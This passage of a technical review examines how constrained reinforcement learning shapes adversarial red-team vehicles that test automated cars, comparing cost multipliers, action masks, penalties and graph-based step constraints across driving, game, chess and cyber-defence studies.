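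$$A^{DC}_t=A^R_t-\lambda A^C_t.$$

The combined advantage $A^{DC}$ then takes the place of the ordinary advantage in the clipped PPO objective.

In an invented example, the automated vehicle starts to change lane, and the red-team vehicle is equally likely to hold its speed or close the gap. Holding speed has a reward advantage of 0.1, against −0.1 for closing the gap. But it leaves the lane change unchallenged, so its cost advantage is 0.5, against −0.5 for closing the gap. With a multiplier of 0.1, holding speed has a combined advantage of 0.05 and becomes more likely. Once the multiplier exceeds 0.2, the agent shifts towards closing the gap. At 0.5, for example, the combined advantage of holding speed is −0.15.

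If the multiplier stays fixed, the same calculation follows from a single reward. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost surprise from the reward surprise and collecting terms gives

$$\delta^R_t-\lambda\delta^C_t=(r_t-\lambda c_t)+\gamma\big[V_R(s_{t+1})-\lambda V_C(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[V_R(s_t)-\lambda V_C(s_t)\big].$$

This is the ordinary surprise for an agent whose reward is $r-\lambda c$ and whose critic predicts $V_R-\lambda V_C$. That critic is the right one because expected totals are additive, so the value of the penalised reward is exactly $V_R-\lambda V_C$, as Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) show in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. The weights $(\gamma\kappa)^l$ are the same in both sums, so the equality holds for the whole advantage as well as for each surprise.

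With a fixed multiplier, DC-GPPO has the same objective as the filtered, graph-based PPO trained on the reward $r-\lambda c$. The two programs could still behave a little differently, because two neural networks that learn reward and cost separately make different errors from a single network that learns $r-\lambda c$. The objectives would also no longer be the same if a program rescaled the two advantages separately before combining them.

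### A price without a stated budget

The method may still enforce a budget even though the combined advantage doesn't contain one. In the Lagrangian, the budget $d$ contributes only the term $\lambda d$, which is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the policy update, as the derivation in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows. A method that enforces a budget can therefore use the same advantage formula as one that applies a fixed penalty weight, but the two differ in how they set the weight.

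Chen and colleagues state neither a budget nor a rule for updating the multiplier. They use $\lambda$ for both the multiplier and the decay factor, and their list of settings gives no value for either. They name PPO-Lagrangian as their starting point. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods learn the multiplier. In a multi-agent version, *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), every agent has its own multipliers, which start at zero and change during training. The red-team program may well update its multiplier in a similar way. As published, however, the method could equally be reward shaping, which means adding terms to a reward to steer what the agent learns. Tessler and colleagues use that name for a penalty coefficient that is chosen in advance and kept fixed.

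Tessler et al. trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and compared fixed penalty multipliers with one that the algorithm adjusted. For a swimming robot, fixed multipliers of 0, 0.00001 and 0.1 all left torque above 30%. A multiplier of 100 cut it to 2.4%, but the robot's reward fell to 11.7. The adjusted multiplier gave 24% torque and a reward of 72.7. However, a walking robot met the limit with no penalty and earned a reward of 3,364, whereas the adjusted version earned 592 and slightly exceeded the limit. A multiplier that suited one robot could also fail on another, so a fixed multiplier that works for emergency braking might need retuning for a motorway merge.

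A stated budget would make the red team's cost easy to interpret, like Ubisoft's limit on jumping. A tester could require the red team to ignore no more than one lane change in ten. Once the red team met that target, an adjusted multiplier would fall and the agent would concentrate on its other rewards. A fixed multiplier would keep penalising ignored lane changes at the same rate, however disruptive the red team already was.

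The TTC cost makes such a budget harder to choose. Chen and colleagues combine both costs into one total, which adds ignored lane changes to seconds of time to collision. A budget of zero would probably be impossible to meet, because the red team would incur some cost whenever a crash was not imminent. Separate budgets for the two costs would avoid combining different units.

### A cost that pushes towards attack

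A cost in a constrained decision process normally restrains the agent. Driving research usually uses time-to-collision (TTC) this way, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists TTC penalties among the rewards that discourage imminent collisions. In the simulator *SceneFactory* (2026), ordinary driving agents lose reward in inverse proportion to TTC. With a weight of 0.10, the loss is 0.05 at two seconds and 0.01 at ten.

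The red team's cost works in the opposite direction, so it is low when a crash is two seconds away and high when it is ten seconds away. Keeping the cost under the budget therefore requires the red team to pose at least a certain level of threat. Only the filter makes the red team better behaved, even though the soft half of the design is also called a constraint. The cost makes gaps in the filter more serious, because a larger multiplier gives the red team more incentive to use any illegal manoeuvre that the filter has missed.

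The penalty for not interfering could even conflict with the legal constraints. Wang and colleagues restrict the tested car's acceleration once TTC falls below a threshold. If the red team's filter used the same rule, a red-team vehicle approaching from behind would be penalised for a long TTC, then restricted from accelerating to shorten it further, though one in front could still brake. Some traffic codes also forbid drivers to speed up while being overtaken, and speeding up is an obvious way for a red-team vehicle to block a lane change.

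### Collision rates

Chen and colleagues trained each version of the red team for 500 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds to draw their learning curves. Test runs lasted roughly eight to eleven seconds, so if training episodes were about as long, 500 of them amount to little more than an hour of simulated driving. The table gives the share of test runs in which the automated vehicle crashed.

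| Red team | One red-team vehicle | Several red-team vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None, scripted braking only | 5% | not reported |
| PPO | 37% | 67% |
| Graph D3QN | 50% | 55% |
| PPO with filter and graph (GPPO) | 52% | 70% |
| The same with the cost added (DC-GPPO) | 75% | 85% |

Graph D3QN is an algorithm that learns by estimating the value of each action.

Replacing scripted braking with a trained opponent raised the figure from 5% to 37%, a sevenfold increase, without the graph or the cost. The headline 17-fold increase, from 5% to 85%, compares scripted braking with several coordinated vehicles that have the filter, the graph and the cost, so it cannot be credited to any one of them.

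GPPO adds both the filter and the graph to PPO. The collision rate rises by 15 points with one red-team vehicle and by 3 with several, but this comparison cannot show which addition was responsible. In principle, removing actions cannot improve the best available policy, since an unrestricted agent could always choose to obey the rules. It can speed up learning by keeping the agent from wasting time on useless moves, which matters when training is so short. If plain PPO ran without the filter, as the description of GPPO suggests, some of its crashes may also have involved illegal manoeuvres. Testing one version with only the filter and another with only the graph would separate their effects.

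Graph D3QN and GPPO differ in their learning algorithm and probably also in their filter. Their results are almost equal with one red-team vehicle and 15 points apart with several.

The study's cleanest comparison is between training with and without the two added costs. Adding them raises the collision rate from 52% to 75% with one red-team vehicle and from 70% to 85% with several. Because both are added at once, the gain may come from the penalty for ignoring a lane change or just from the TTC cost, which gives the agent feedback on its approach long before any crash.

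Wu and colleagues tested the second possibility in their own program by removing one reward term at a time. Without the TTC term, the share of runs in which TTC fell below three seconds dropped from 10.0% to 7.1%. Without the closeness term, it dropped only to 9.4%, which is within the margin of error. Crashes caused by the tested car also became rarer, but only slightly, from 0.7% to about half a percent. The result supports the idea that TTC is a useful training signal. But the program only chooses starting positions, after which the cars drive normally, and a program rewarded for low TTC would be expected to produce more runs with low TTC.

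Chen and colleagues don't report the number of test runs or any spread around the collision rates. The rates are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 runs per version. If there were 100, the 23-point gain from the cost is about 3.5 times its standard error and the 15-point gain with several vehicles is about 2.5 times its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance in the test runs. The 3-point difference between PPO and GPPO with several vehicles could easily be due to chance. These estimates leave out variation between trained red teams, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

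The other measurements are little help in explaining how the red team caused its crashes. With one red-team vehicle, the automated vehicle's average lateral acceleration was 0.16 m/s² with and without the penalty, which would fit an opponent that blocks lane changes before they begin. With several, it rose from 0.26 to 0.34 m/s² when the penalty was added, which would fit more swerving. But a crash ends a run early and so alters every average, and none of these numbers shows whether a careful driver would have avoided the collision.

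### What the red team may learn from the penalty

The study doesn't analyse the red team's habits, so this account infers them from the reward design. The most useful habit would be timely blocking. Suppose a crash earns a reward of 10 and lies three seconds ahead when the automated vehicle begins to change lane. After discounting, the crash adds only about 0.4 to the value of blocking at that moment. With a multiplier of 1, the immediate penalty for passivity is 1 and isn't discounted, so it can teach the agent to react at the right moment when the crash reward would not.

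The cost could also improve the red team's positioning. When the filter leaves no legal way to interfere, the agent incurs the same cost whatever it does, so the cost doesn't affect its immediate choice. But the cost critic learns to predict high costs from such positions, so the agent learns to avoid the earlier moves that lead to them and stays where it can interfere legally.

The corresponding risk is that the agent will threaten the automated vehicle constantly, because the TTC penalty applies at every step. A red-team vehicle in front might tap its brakes repeatedly, each tap legal by itself. Few human drivers behave like that for a whole journey. The tests would also miss failures that occur only after a quiet stretch, such as a slow reaction to the first sudden braking after a minute of steady traffic.

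A penalty at every step also gives the agent a reason to end the run early. If the TTC penalty averages 0.1 a step, the discounted total over a long run is about 1, and a crash avoids the part not yet incurred. The red team would then favour the quickest crash over a more revealing one that takes longer to set up.

A positive reward for closeness creates the opposite incentive, to linger. Humeniuk and colleagues reward their adversary for each step it spends inside the safe distance. Staying at half that distance for a full 40-step episode earns 20 points before discounting, so they set the bonus for a valid crash higher, at 30. The penalty for an invalid crash after a cut-in five metres too close is only 1 point, so their adversary avoids invalid crashes mainly because it would lose the bonus.

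Other reward designs penalise an agent when its own speed drops too low. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the adversarial car receives a constant penalty below a minimum speed, which should stop it from winning by parking in the road. Its reward for blocking and hard braking is weighted by $\sin\alpha$ and its reward for efficient driving by $\cos\alpha$, so a tester can adjust the car's aggression by changing $\alpha$. In SceneFactory, ordinary drivers lose 0.05 when they drop below 1 m/s and 6 when they collide. If the low-speed penalty applies at every step, waiting for 120 steps is penalised as heavily as a crash, and a driver might take a risk to avoid the wait.

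Speed is easier to measure than disruption, but it can be a poor measure of a test adversary. A car that stops legally in front of the automated vehicle may be the hardest test of all, yet it would count as idle, while one cruising at 14 m/s in the far lane would not, even though it challenges nobody. The red team's penalty for not interfering is closer to what a tester wants, but someone has to define what counts as interfering.

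An adversary can also learn without any penalty for idling. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) give their adversary a reward of 1 if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both cars crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. The tested car's average reward fell when it met this adversary. They did not train a version with an idle penalty, so the result doesn't show whether one would have helped. Their attempts to tune the tested car's reward show how easily reward shaping can produce unintended behaviour. A large bonus for speed made the car accelerate constantly and crash early. A later version kept changing lanes until they added a small reward for staying in the right-hand lane.

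The red team might also settle on one attack and repeat it. Its collision reward is constant, so repeating a crash earns as much as finding a new kind, and nothing in the costs favours variety. Chen and colleagues say that the red team generated various corner cases, but they support this with eight plotted runs and do not count distinct failures.

Wu and colleagues found that a method can cause many crashes without exposing a variety of failures. A simple rule that placed the adversarial car within ten metres of the tested vehicle led to crashes in 9.1% of runs, compared with 4.2% for their trained program. But the tested vehicle caused the crash in slightly fewer runs under the rule (0.9% of all runs, against 1.0%), and the close placements produced only one type of failure.

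Humeniuk and colleagues count types of crashes by turning each crash into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouping the sequences that differ by only a few events. This reduced about 200 distinct failures per tested controller to roughly 12 patterns. The same procedure would work on the red team's recorded crashes. If 75 crashes in 100 runs all fell into one group, the red team would have found only one weakness.

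## Masks compared with penalties in lane choice, exploration games and chess

A mask and a penalty can rule out the same manoeuvre, but they produce different agents. When a penalised agent adjusts its network after an illegal attempt, the adjustment can also affect situations where the manoeuvre would have been legal. A masked agent makes no such adjustment because it cannot attempt the illegal manoeuvre. Direct comparisons come from lane choice, factory scheduling and exploration games, and a chess study connects the two methods in theory. None of this work involves an agent trained to make another system fail, so its lessons for red-team vehicles are inferences.

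### How a mask enters the network

For each action $a$, a policy network outputs a score $z_a(s)$, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. The number of outputs is fixed, so a program can't delete the output for an action that is illegal at the moment. It sets the logit to minus infinity instead, which makes the exponential zero. With $m(s,a)=1$ for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked softmax is

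$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,e^{z_b(s)}}.$$

Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, give an example in which three actions have equal logits, so each has a probability of one third. If the mask forbids the third action, its probability drops to exactly zero and the other two rise to one half. The red-team filter's rescaling gives the same probabilities.

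The mask also changes what the agent learns. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO follow the derivative of the log probability of the action taken:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_m(a\mid s)}{\partial z_b(s)}=\begin{cases}\mathbb{I}[a=b]-\pi_m(b\mid s) & \text{if } b \text{ is permitted}\\ 0 & \text{if } b \text{ is forbidden.}\end{cases}$$

The logit of a forbidden action doesn't affect $\pi_m$, so the gradient with respect to it is zero. If the agent takes the first action in the three-action example and it turns out well, the first logit rises in proportion to 0.5, the second falls by the same amount, and the third gets no gradient.

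Masking works only if the program also uses the masked probabilities when it updates the policy. If it filters the agent's choice but computes the update from the ordinary softmax, an illegal action's logit falls whenever another action succeeds, even though the agent could not have chosen the illegal one. In PPO, both the old and new probabilities in the ratio $\rho_t$ must therefore be masked.

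### Masking the choice but not the value

Some agents learn the values of actions instead of probabilities. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

If the agent trains as usual, blocking illegal actions only when it picks one leaves them in the maximum used to compute a state's value. That value can therefore include rewards that only an illegal action would collect.

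Kalweit and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small decision tree. At the first fork, one road gives a return of 2. The other leads to a second fork, where a forbidden branch gives 3 and a permitted branch gives 1. Ordinary Q-learning values the second road at 3, so the agent takes it. The mask then blocks the forbidden branch, and the agent obeys the rule but gets only 1. Their method, constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum over permitted actions only. This lowers the value of the second road to 1, so the agent takes the first road and gets 2, the best legal return.

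A red-team vehicle with the first kind of mask might line up for an illegal side impact, be blocked, and miss a legal attack it could have prepared instead. Value-based agents, such as the graph D3QN in Chen and colleagues' comparison, run this risk if the filter acts only on the choice of action. PPO largely avoids it because its critic learns from the rewards the filtered policy received.

A penalty can also correct the values in the tree, but the agent has to discover each forbidden state. Kalweit and colleagues compared their masked update with Q-learning that used an infinite penalty for unsafe states. The masked update needed 25% fewer samples when the tree had one tempting but unsafe branch, and up to 90% fewer when it had ten.

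### Lane choice on a motorway

Kalweit and colleagues (2020) then tested the method on lane changes in SUMO. The learning algorithms are old, but the comparison is directly relevant. The car could keep its lane, move left or move right, while the simulator controlled its speed and its distance from the car ahead. The car earned the most reward at its desired speed.

The car had to follow three rules. A lane change had to be safe. The car had to keep right, as German law requires, when its own lane and the one to its right were both clear for at least 10 seconds. It could also make at most two lane changes in 10 seconds.

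The limit on lane changes covers several steps, so the current state alone doesn't determine which actions the limit permits. Kalweit and colleagues trained extra network outputs to predict how many lane changes the current policy would make over the next five two-second steps, and masked any action that would take the predicted number above two. The fixed horizon removes the need for discounting, so the designer can state the limit as a number of lane changes. But the network learns these predictions, so this part of the mask can be wrong.

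They compared the masked update with two kinds of penalty. Reward shaping subtracted weighted penalties for changing lanes and for driving away from the right-hand lane. The other, which they treat as a Lagrangian method, added a term to the training loss that pulled the values of rule-breaking actions towards zero. They tried 50 sets of weights for each. The resulting cars either drove fast and broke the rules often, or obeyed the rules but drove slowly.

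The car with the masked update followed all three rules at every step, drove close to its desired speed, and varied least across ten training runs. The car with a mask only on its choices did worst and did not change lanes in any run, perhaps because it kept choosing moves whose value depended on later illegal ones.

Both penalised cars also had the safety mask when they picked actions, so the comparison tests penalties only on the other two rules. The penalty weights were also fixed during training. A multiplier adjusted during training, like Tessler and colleagues', might have found a better compromise.

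Kalweit and colleagues also trained a car on recordings from real German motorways. It performed as well as the car trained in simulation when the test road held 20 to 40 vehicles, but their performance differed at 50 or more. Learning from recordings could also suit adversarial agents. The recordings may include drivers who break rules, but the masked maximum keeps the value of their illegal moves from spreading to earlier states.

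### How a penalty suppresses legal actions

Stappert and colleagues compared a mask with an explicit penalty in a car factory's paint shop. Their agent stores cars in lanes and retrieves them in an order that needs few changes of paint colour. Storing a car in a full lane or retrieving one from an empty lane is invalid. With a penalty of 10 for each invalid action, the agent took 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward. With a mask, its reward was positive from the first episode, partly because a masked agent can never incur the penalty.

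A penalised agent wastes time on invalid attempts. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause of slow learning. In its example, an agent walks down a corridor to a staircase, where it has to choose "descend". Descending achieves nothing in the corridor, so each update there makes the action less likely. The network uses the same weights in every state, so the action also becomes less likely at the staircase. By the time the agent arrives, it hardly ever tries to descend.

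This doesn't require an explicit penalty, because the invalid action only has to be worth less than a valid one. A penalty increases this difference in value, so it should speed up the decline.

To derive a bound, Zabounidis and colleagues write each logit as $z_a(s)=\phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state, and $w_a$ contains the weights for action $a$. Suppose $a$ is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in an unvisited state $s^*$. One update with step size $\eta$ lowers the logit at $s^*$ by

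$$\kappa=\eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big],$$

where the average runs over visited states and $A$ is the advantage. If $K$ is the sum of these reductions over all updates so far, and the policy started with equal probabilities for all $n$ actions, then

$$\pi(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

The bound holds because softmax updates leave the sum of the logits unchanged. If the logits all start at zero, their average stays at zero, so the sum of their exponentials is at least $n$, while the exponential for the suppressed action is $e^{-K}$.

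The theorem has two conditions. In every visited state, the invalid action must be worth less than the best valid action by some margin. The features of $s^*$ must also overlap with the weighted average of the visited states' features, so that $\kappa$ is positive.

For a red-team vehicle with 23 actions, each action starts with a probability of about 0.043. If $K$ reaches 5, the bound is $e^{-5}/23$, or about 0.0003, so the agent would try the forbidden action at most about once in 3,400 opportunities. A mask removes these updates because the forbidden action has no gradient in the visited states.

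Many programs also reward a policy for staying random, which sets a minimum for an action's probability of $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the weight on randomness. With $r_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.01$, this minimum is $e^{-1000}$, which is too small to offer practical protection. A much larger $\beta$ would help but also make the agent act more randomly everywhere else.

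### Results in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the player crafts tools and descends through a dungeon. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a MiniHack corridor with 11 actions, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

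The difference in final scores was much smaller. With the largest network, the masked agent scored 45.6 in Craftax and the unmasked agent 43.9. In an older version of the game, the unmasked agent was slightly ahead, at 19.2 against 18.9. The main drawback of training without a mask was slower learning. In the MiniHack corridor, the unmasked agent needed 84% of its training to reach a full score, compared with 63% for the masked agent, although both figures varied by more than ten points between runs.

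The masked agents failed when Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask. The agents had never needed to recognise when an action was valid, and their networks represented valid and invalid situations almost identically. To correct this, the researchers trained the network to predict which actions the mask would permit, giving more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. The predictions could then replace the true mask.

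| Training in Craftax, largest network | Score with the true mask | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | not applicable | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and learned validity predictor | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The third agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions instead of the true mask, about 2% below the 43.9 of the agent trained without a mask. The learned mask avoids the long delay in training and the collapse to −0.9, but the same agent scored 48.8 with the true mask, 5.6 points higher than with its predictions.

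### Manoeuvres that are only rarely legal

These results come from games, so applying them to driving is an inference. Suppose a solid line runs along most of a road, and a red-team vehicle can legally cut in at only 1% of its decisions. At ten decisions a second, it has 360 legal opportunities in an hour. If it is equally likely to choose any of its 23 actions, it tries the cut-in about 16 times. If the probability of choosing the cut-in is instead 0.0003, the expected number of attempts is about 0.1, so it would most likely never try. Chen and colleagues' red teams may have trained for little more than an hour in total.

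But the first condition of the theorem works differently for an adversary. An invalid action in Craftax is useless, whereas an illegal cut-in may cause the crash that the red team wants. If the penalty is too small, the condition fails and the agent learns to break the law. A penalty large enough to prevent this satisfies the condition, but the agent may also stop trying the cut-in where it is legal. No single penalty is certain to avoid both problems, particularly if the network can't easily distinguish legal cut-ins from illegal ones. For example, a network that doesn't receive road markings as input would have to infer from position where the line is broken.

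A mask computed from the map keeps the cut-in available at the gap. But given the collapse to −0.9, a tester who moves a masked red-team vehicle to another simulator should move the mask with it, because the agent may not have learned which manoeuvres are illegal.

### Masks that remove too much

Some masks also block actions that the rules allow. Stappert and colleagues trained an agent to keep a building's power use below a limit by switching off the air conditioning, which it could do at most three times a day. Without a mask, it succeeded in none of 100 test runs. With a mask that let it switch off only when forecast use was at least 1.20, just below the limit of 1.24, its success rate was 100% with perfect forecasts and between 34% and 85% with noisy ones.

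The same approach sometimes did harm in a stock-ordering problem, where a mask kept the agent's orders close to a standard rule of thumb or above it. Masking raised the agent's costs when running out of stock was cheap, because the rule of thumb was not optimal, but reduced them when running out was expensive.

A tester might similarly forbid a red-team vehicle from braking unless the automated vehicle is close behind. This could speed up training, but it would build in the tester's idea of an attack. The tests would never include hard braking far ahead, which might confuse the automated vehicle through the reactions of the cars in between.

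### From a finite penalty to a hard rule

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, train language models to play chess and describe masks and penalties in a single formula. The prompt lists the allowed moves $\mathcal{M}$, but the model can still write down any other move, because the program doesn't alter its logits. If it does, the attempt ends and a fixed penalty $P$ replaces the usual reward:

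$$\tilde R(s,a)=\begin{cases}R(s,a) & \text{if } a\in\mathcal{M}\\ -P & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a finite $P$, the constraint is soft. As $P$ grows without limit, any fixed positive chance of choosing an unlisted move makes the expected reward arbitrarily low. The best policy therefore gives such moves zero probability, as a mask does.

In the chess study, listed moves score between 0 and 1 and unlisted moves score 0, so any positive penalty on unlisted moves is enough to make every listed move better than any unlisted one. An adversarial car is usually still rewarded for an illegal crash, so it needs a larger penalty.

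Training does not produce an optimal policy, and a softmax without a mask gives every action some probability. Suppose the model has one listed move worth 0.5 and one unlisted move that earns only the penalty, and training rewards randomness with a weight of 0.5. The best policy under this objective picks the unlisted move about 5% of the time at a penalty of 1 and about 0.002% at a penalty of 5, and no finite penalty reduces the probability to zero.

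A very large penalty can also stop the model from learning which listed move is best. Zhang and colleagues sample eight answers to each prompt and score each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards. If one of the eight is an unlisted move, its score levels off at about −2.5 as the penalty $P$ grows, and the seven listed moves all approach the same score, just under 0.4, even if their rewards differ.

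The chess experiments test a way of making the model explore. They don't compare a mask with a penalty, because all the reinforcement-learning versions penalise invalid moves. If the best move is not among the model's eight answers, the program removes from the list any moves the model has already tried and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds. On chess puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the shrinking list.

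A tester could adapt the idea to a red team that keeps repeating one attack. For example, once the red team has caused a crash by braking, the tester could mask hard braking and see whether the red team finds another weakness.

### States with no legal action

If a mask forbids every action in a state by setting its logit to minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero. Some programs instead set forbidden logits to a large negative number, such as −20, but then all 23 actions become equally likely in that state, including the most dangerous ones.

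*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives a procedure for avoiding states with no permitted action when every action has a predictable result. The procedure finds these states and removes every action that leads to one of them. This may leave other states without a permitted action, so it repeats the process until nothing changes.

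For example, a car approaching a barrier between two solid lines at 14 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s², needs $14^2/(2\times 5)=19.6$ metres to stop. At 10 metres from the barrier, a filter that checks only the next 0.1-second step lets the car continue because it will travel only 1.4 metres in that time, even though a collision is already unavoidable. Working backwards from the barrier removes the actions that lead to this position, and then those that lead to earlier positions from which a collision is unavoidable. The resulting filter makes the car brake while it still has about 20 metres to stop.

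In traffic, a red-team vehicle may have a legal way out only if the car beside it keeps its speed. A designer could remove every action that might lead to a state without legal options, but in dense traffic this could leave almost no actions. Scobee and Sastry handle random outcomes by omitting those that lead to such states and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This suits their aim of explaining demonstrations assumed to contain no violations, but it would not protect a vehicle that encounters one of the omitted outcomes.

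Kalweit and colleagues avoid the problem by treating driving straight on as always safe and giving safety priority when rules conflict. This is reasonable because the simulator's speed controller can slow the car in its lane. A red-team vehicle that controls its own speed would need another fallback, such as braking within its lane.

The choice of fallback when no legal action remains matters more for an adversary than for an ordinary driver. If the program lifts the mask, the agent can gain access to illegal manoeuvres by steering into situations that leave it no legal action, and a reward for crashes may teach it to do so. A tester should therefore count how often the fallback occurs and examine any crash that follows it.

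### Masks that an agent has to learn

A mask can often encode traffic law, but human likeness is harder to specify, and some checks need a slow simulation. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) study an agent that has to learn the mask while it acts. They argue against teaching the mask through penalties, because a penalty mixes a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, with possibly noisy rewards in one signal. A learner that records permissions separately from rewards has no reason to repeat a known violation.

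In this model, each state and action has $d$ known features, and the action is valid if a weighted sum of these features is positive. The agent doesn't know the weights, but each attempt reveals the exact sum. It can then sort actions into those that must be valid, those that must be invalid, and those still uncertain. Each attempt at an uncertain action gives it a new equation for the weights, so an agent that avoids actions it knows to be invalid makes at most $d$ mistakes.

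A safe-distance rule could fit this model. The margin between the actual gap and the required gap can be written as a weighted sum of five features: the gap, the following car's speed, the squares of both cars' speeds, and a constant. An agent that observed the exact margin after each cut-in would then make at most five mistakes. A human judge who answers only "plausible" or "implausible" gives much less information, and different judges may disagree.

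Reboul and colleagues propose two ways to explore. The first assumes the most favourable mask that fits the evidence and follows the best plan under it. The second uses only actions known to be valid until it reaches an uncertain one, and earns a bonus for reaching it. The second method can look for places to test uncertain actions where a failure would lose little reward. An invalid action ends the episode, so testing one at the start can lose the whole reward, while a test at the last step may give the same information and lose only a single reward. In 1,000 small random problems, the two methods performed similarly when the agent knew nothing about the mask. The second was usually better when the agent already knew a similar mask. The experiments did not include penalties.

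An agent can also learn rules from other drivers' behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's program looks for routes that would earn a high reward but nobody takes, and infers which constraint best explains their absence. It detected an obstacle on the floor from the paths of 16 volunteers, but also inferred three constraints that did not exist. The method can learn a rule only if every demonstration obeys it, so it would miss the rule against crossing a solid line if even one driver crossed.

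Even an accurate learned mask can be too unreliable to support claims that an agent's manoeuvres are legal. Zabounidis and colleagues report 99% accuracy for their validity predictor. If errors on different actions were independent, a mask over 23 actions with that accuracy would contain at least one error in about 21% of states.

### Continuous actions

Continuous control, which Chen and colleagues plan to adopt, has no list of logits to mask. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, Stolz and colleagues extended masking to continuous actions in 2024. The direct equivalent of the masked softmax restricts a probability density to the permitted set and rescales it:

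$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\int_{\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi(b\mid s)\,db}\quad\text{for } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The integral is usually easy to compute for a single quantity such as acceleration. With steering and acceleration together, the permitted set can have a complicated shape that changes at every step.

Replacing a forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one is simpler. If the vehicle may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², choices of 3, 4 and 5 all become 2. But because those choices then produce the same result, the agent can't learn which is better, and its preferred acceleration may drift far outside the permitted range.

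Another option is to rescale the network's output to the permitted range, so that every output is legal. If the output runs from −1 to 1 and the vehicle may accelerate by between −5 and 2 m/s², an output of 0.5 becomes 0.25 m/s². This works less well when the permitted set has a gap. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side but can't drive straight ahead, it has two separate steering ranges, and a tiny change in the output could switch it from one side to the other.

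Suppression may also work differently for continuous actions. A network for continuous control often outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, so the probabilities of all actions depend on the same few numbers. Lowering the probability of one acceleration changes the probabilities of others even within a single state, and a mask can't protect each action separately as it does with logits. Zabounidis and colleagues tested only discrete actions and caution that continuous ones may behave differently.

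## Graphs that fix which step may follow which

An action mask lists the steps that are legal now, and a graph can also require other steps to come first. Each node stands for a situation and each directed edge for a permitted step, so an agent can choose only among the edges that leave its current node. The edges in Chen and colleagues' weighted graph instead record which vehicles affect each other, and do not rule out any steps.

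Two systems from 2026 use a graph as the constraint. One investigates security alerts on computer networks and learns part of its graph from data. The other schedules factory jobs using a graph that its designers drew by hand. Neither involves an adversarial test agent.

### From a causal model to permitted steps

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe C-MADF, a program that responds to security alerts, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network. Acting on a false alarm can do as much damage as an attack, so they want the program to gather evidence before it intervenes. It moves through a directed acyclic graph of investigation states, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. The graph's edges have a direction, and no route leads back to a state already visited.

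The program first uses past records of processes, logins and network traffic to estimate which measured variables cause which others. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent when certain other variables are held fixed. It then works out the direction of the remaining links.

The second stage turns this causal model into the roadmap. The designers supply the investigation states, and each state has a set of variables that justify entering it. The program adds an edge from one state to another if the designers' scheme allows that progression and the direct causes of the new state's variables are already accounted for. With $E_{\text{road}}$ for the resulting set of edges, the permitted actions in state $s$ are

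$$\mathcal{A}(s)=\{a\in\mathcal{A}\mid a \text{ leads from } s \text{ to some } s' \text{ with } (s\to s')\in E_{\text{road}}\}.$$

The agent has 18 actions, and the program gives zero probability to those without an edge. No edge runs from the initial alert straight to "threat mitigated", so the agent must pass through the evidence states.

Two policies choose from the permitted actions, and the same edges constrain both. The "Blue Team" earns reward for stopping threats, and the "Red Team" for preventing unjustified interventions. The Red Team acts as a cautious second opinion and, despite its name, doesn't imitate an attacker.

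The training rule is a form of Q-learning and, as printed, picks the best next action without restricting the choice to permitted ones. That would let forbidden steps inflate the value of a state, the fault that Kalweit and colleagues demonstrated. But Zhang, Goel and Ahmad also state that learning stays within the permitted steps, so the program may well also apply the mask in this rule.

### Firm edges and doubtful ones

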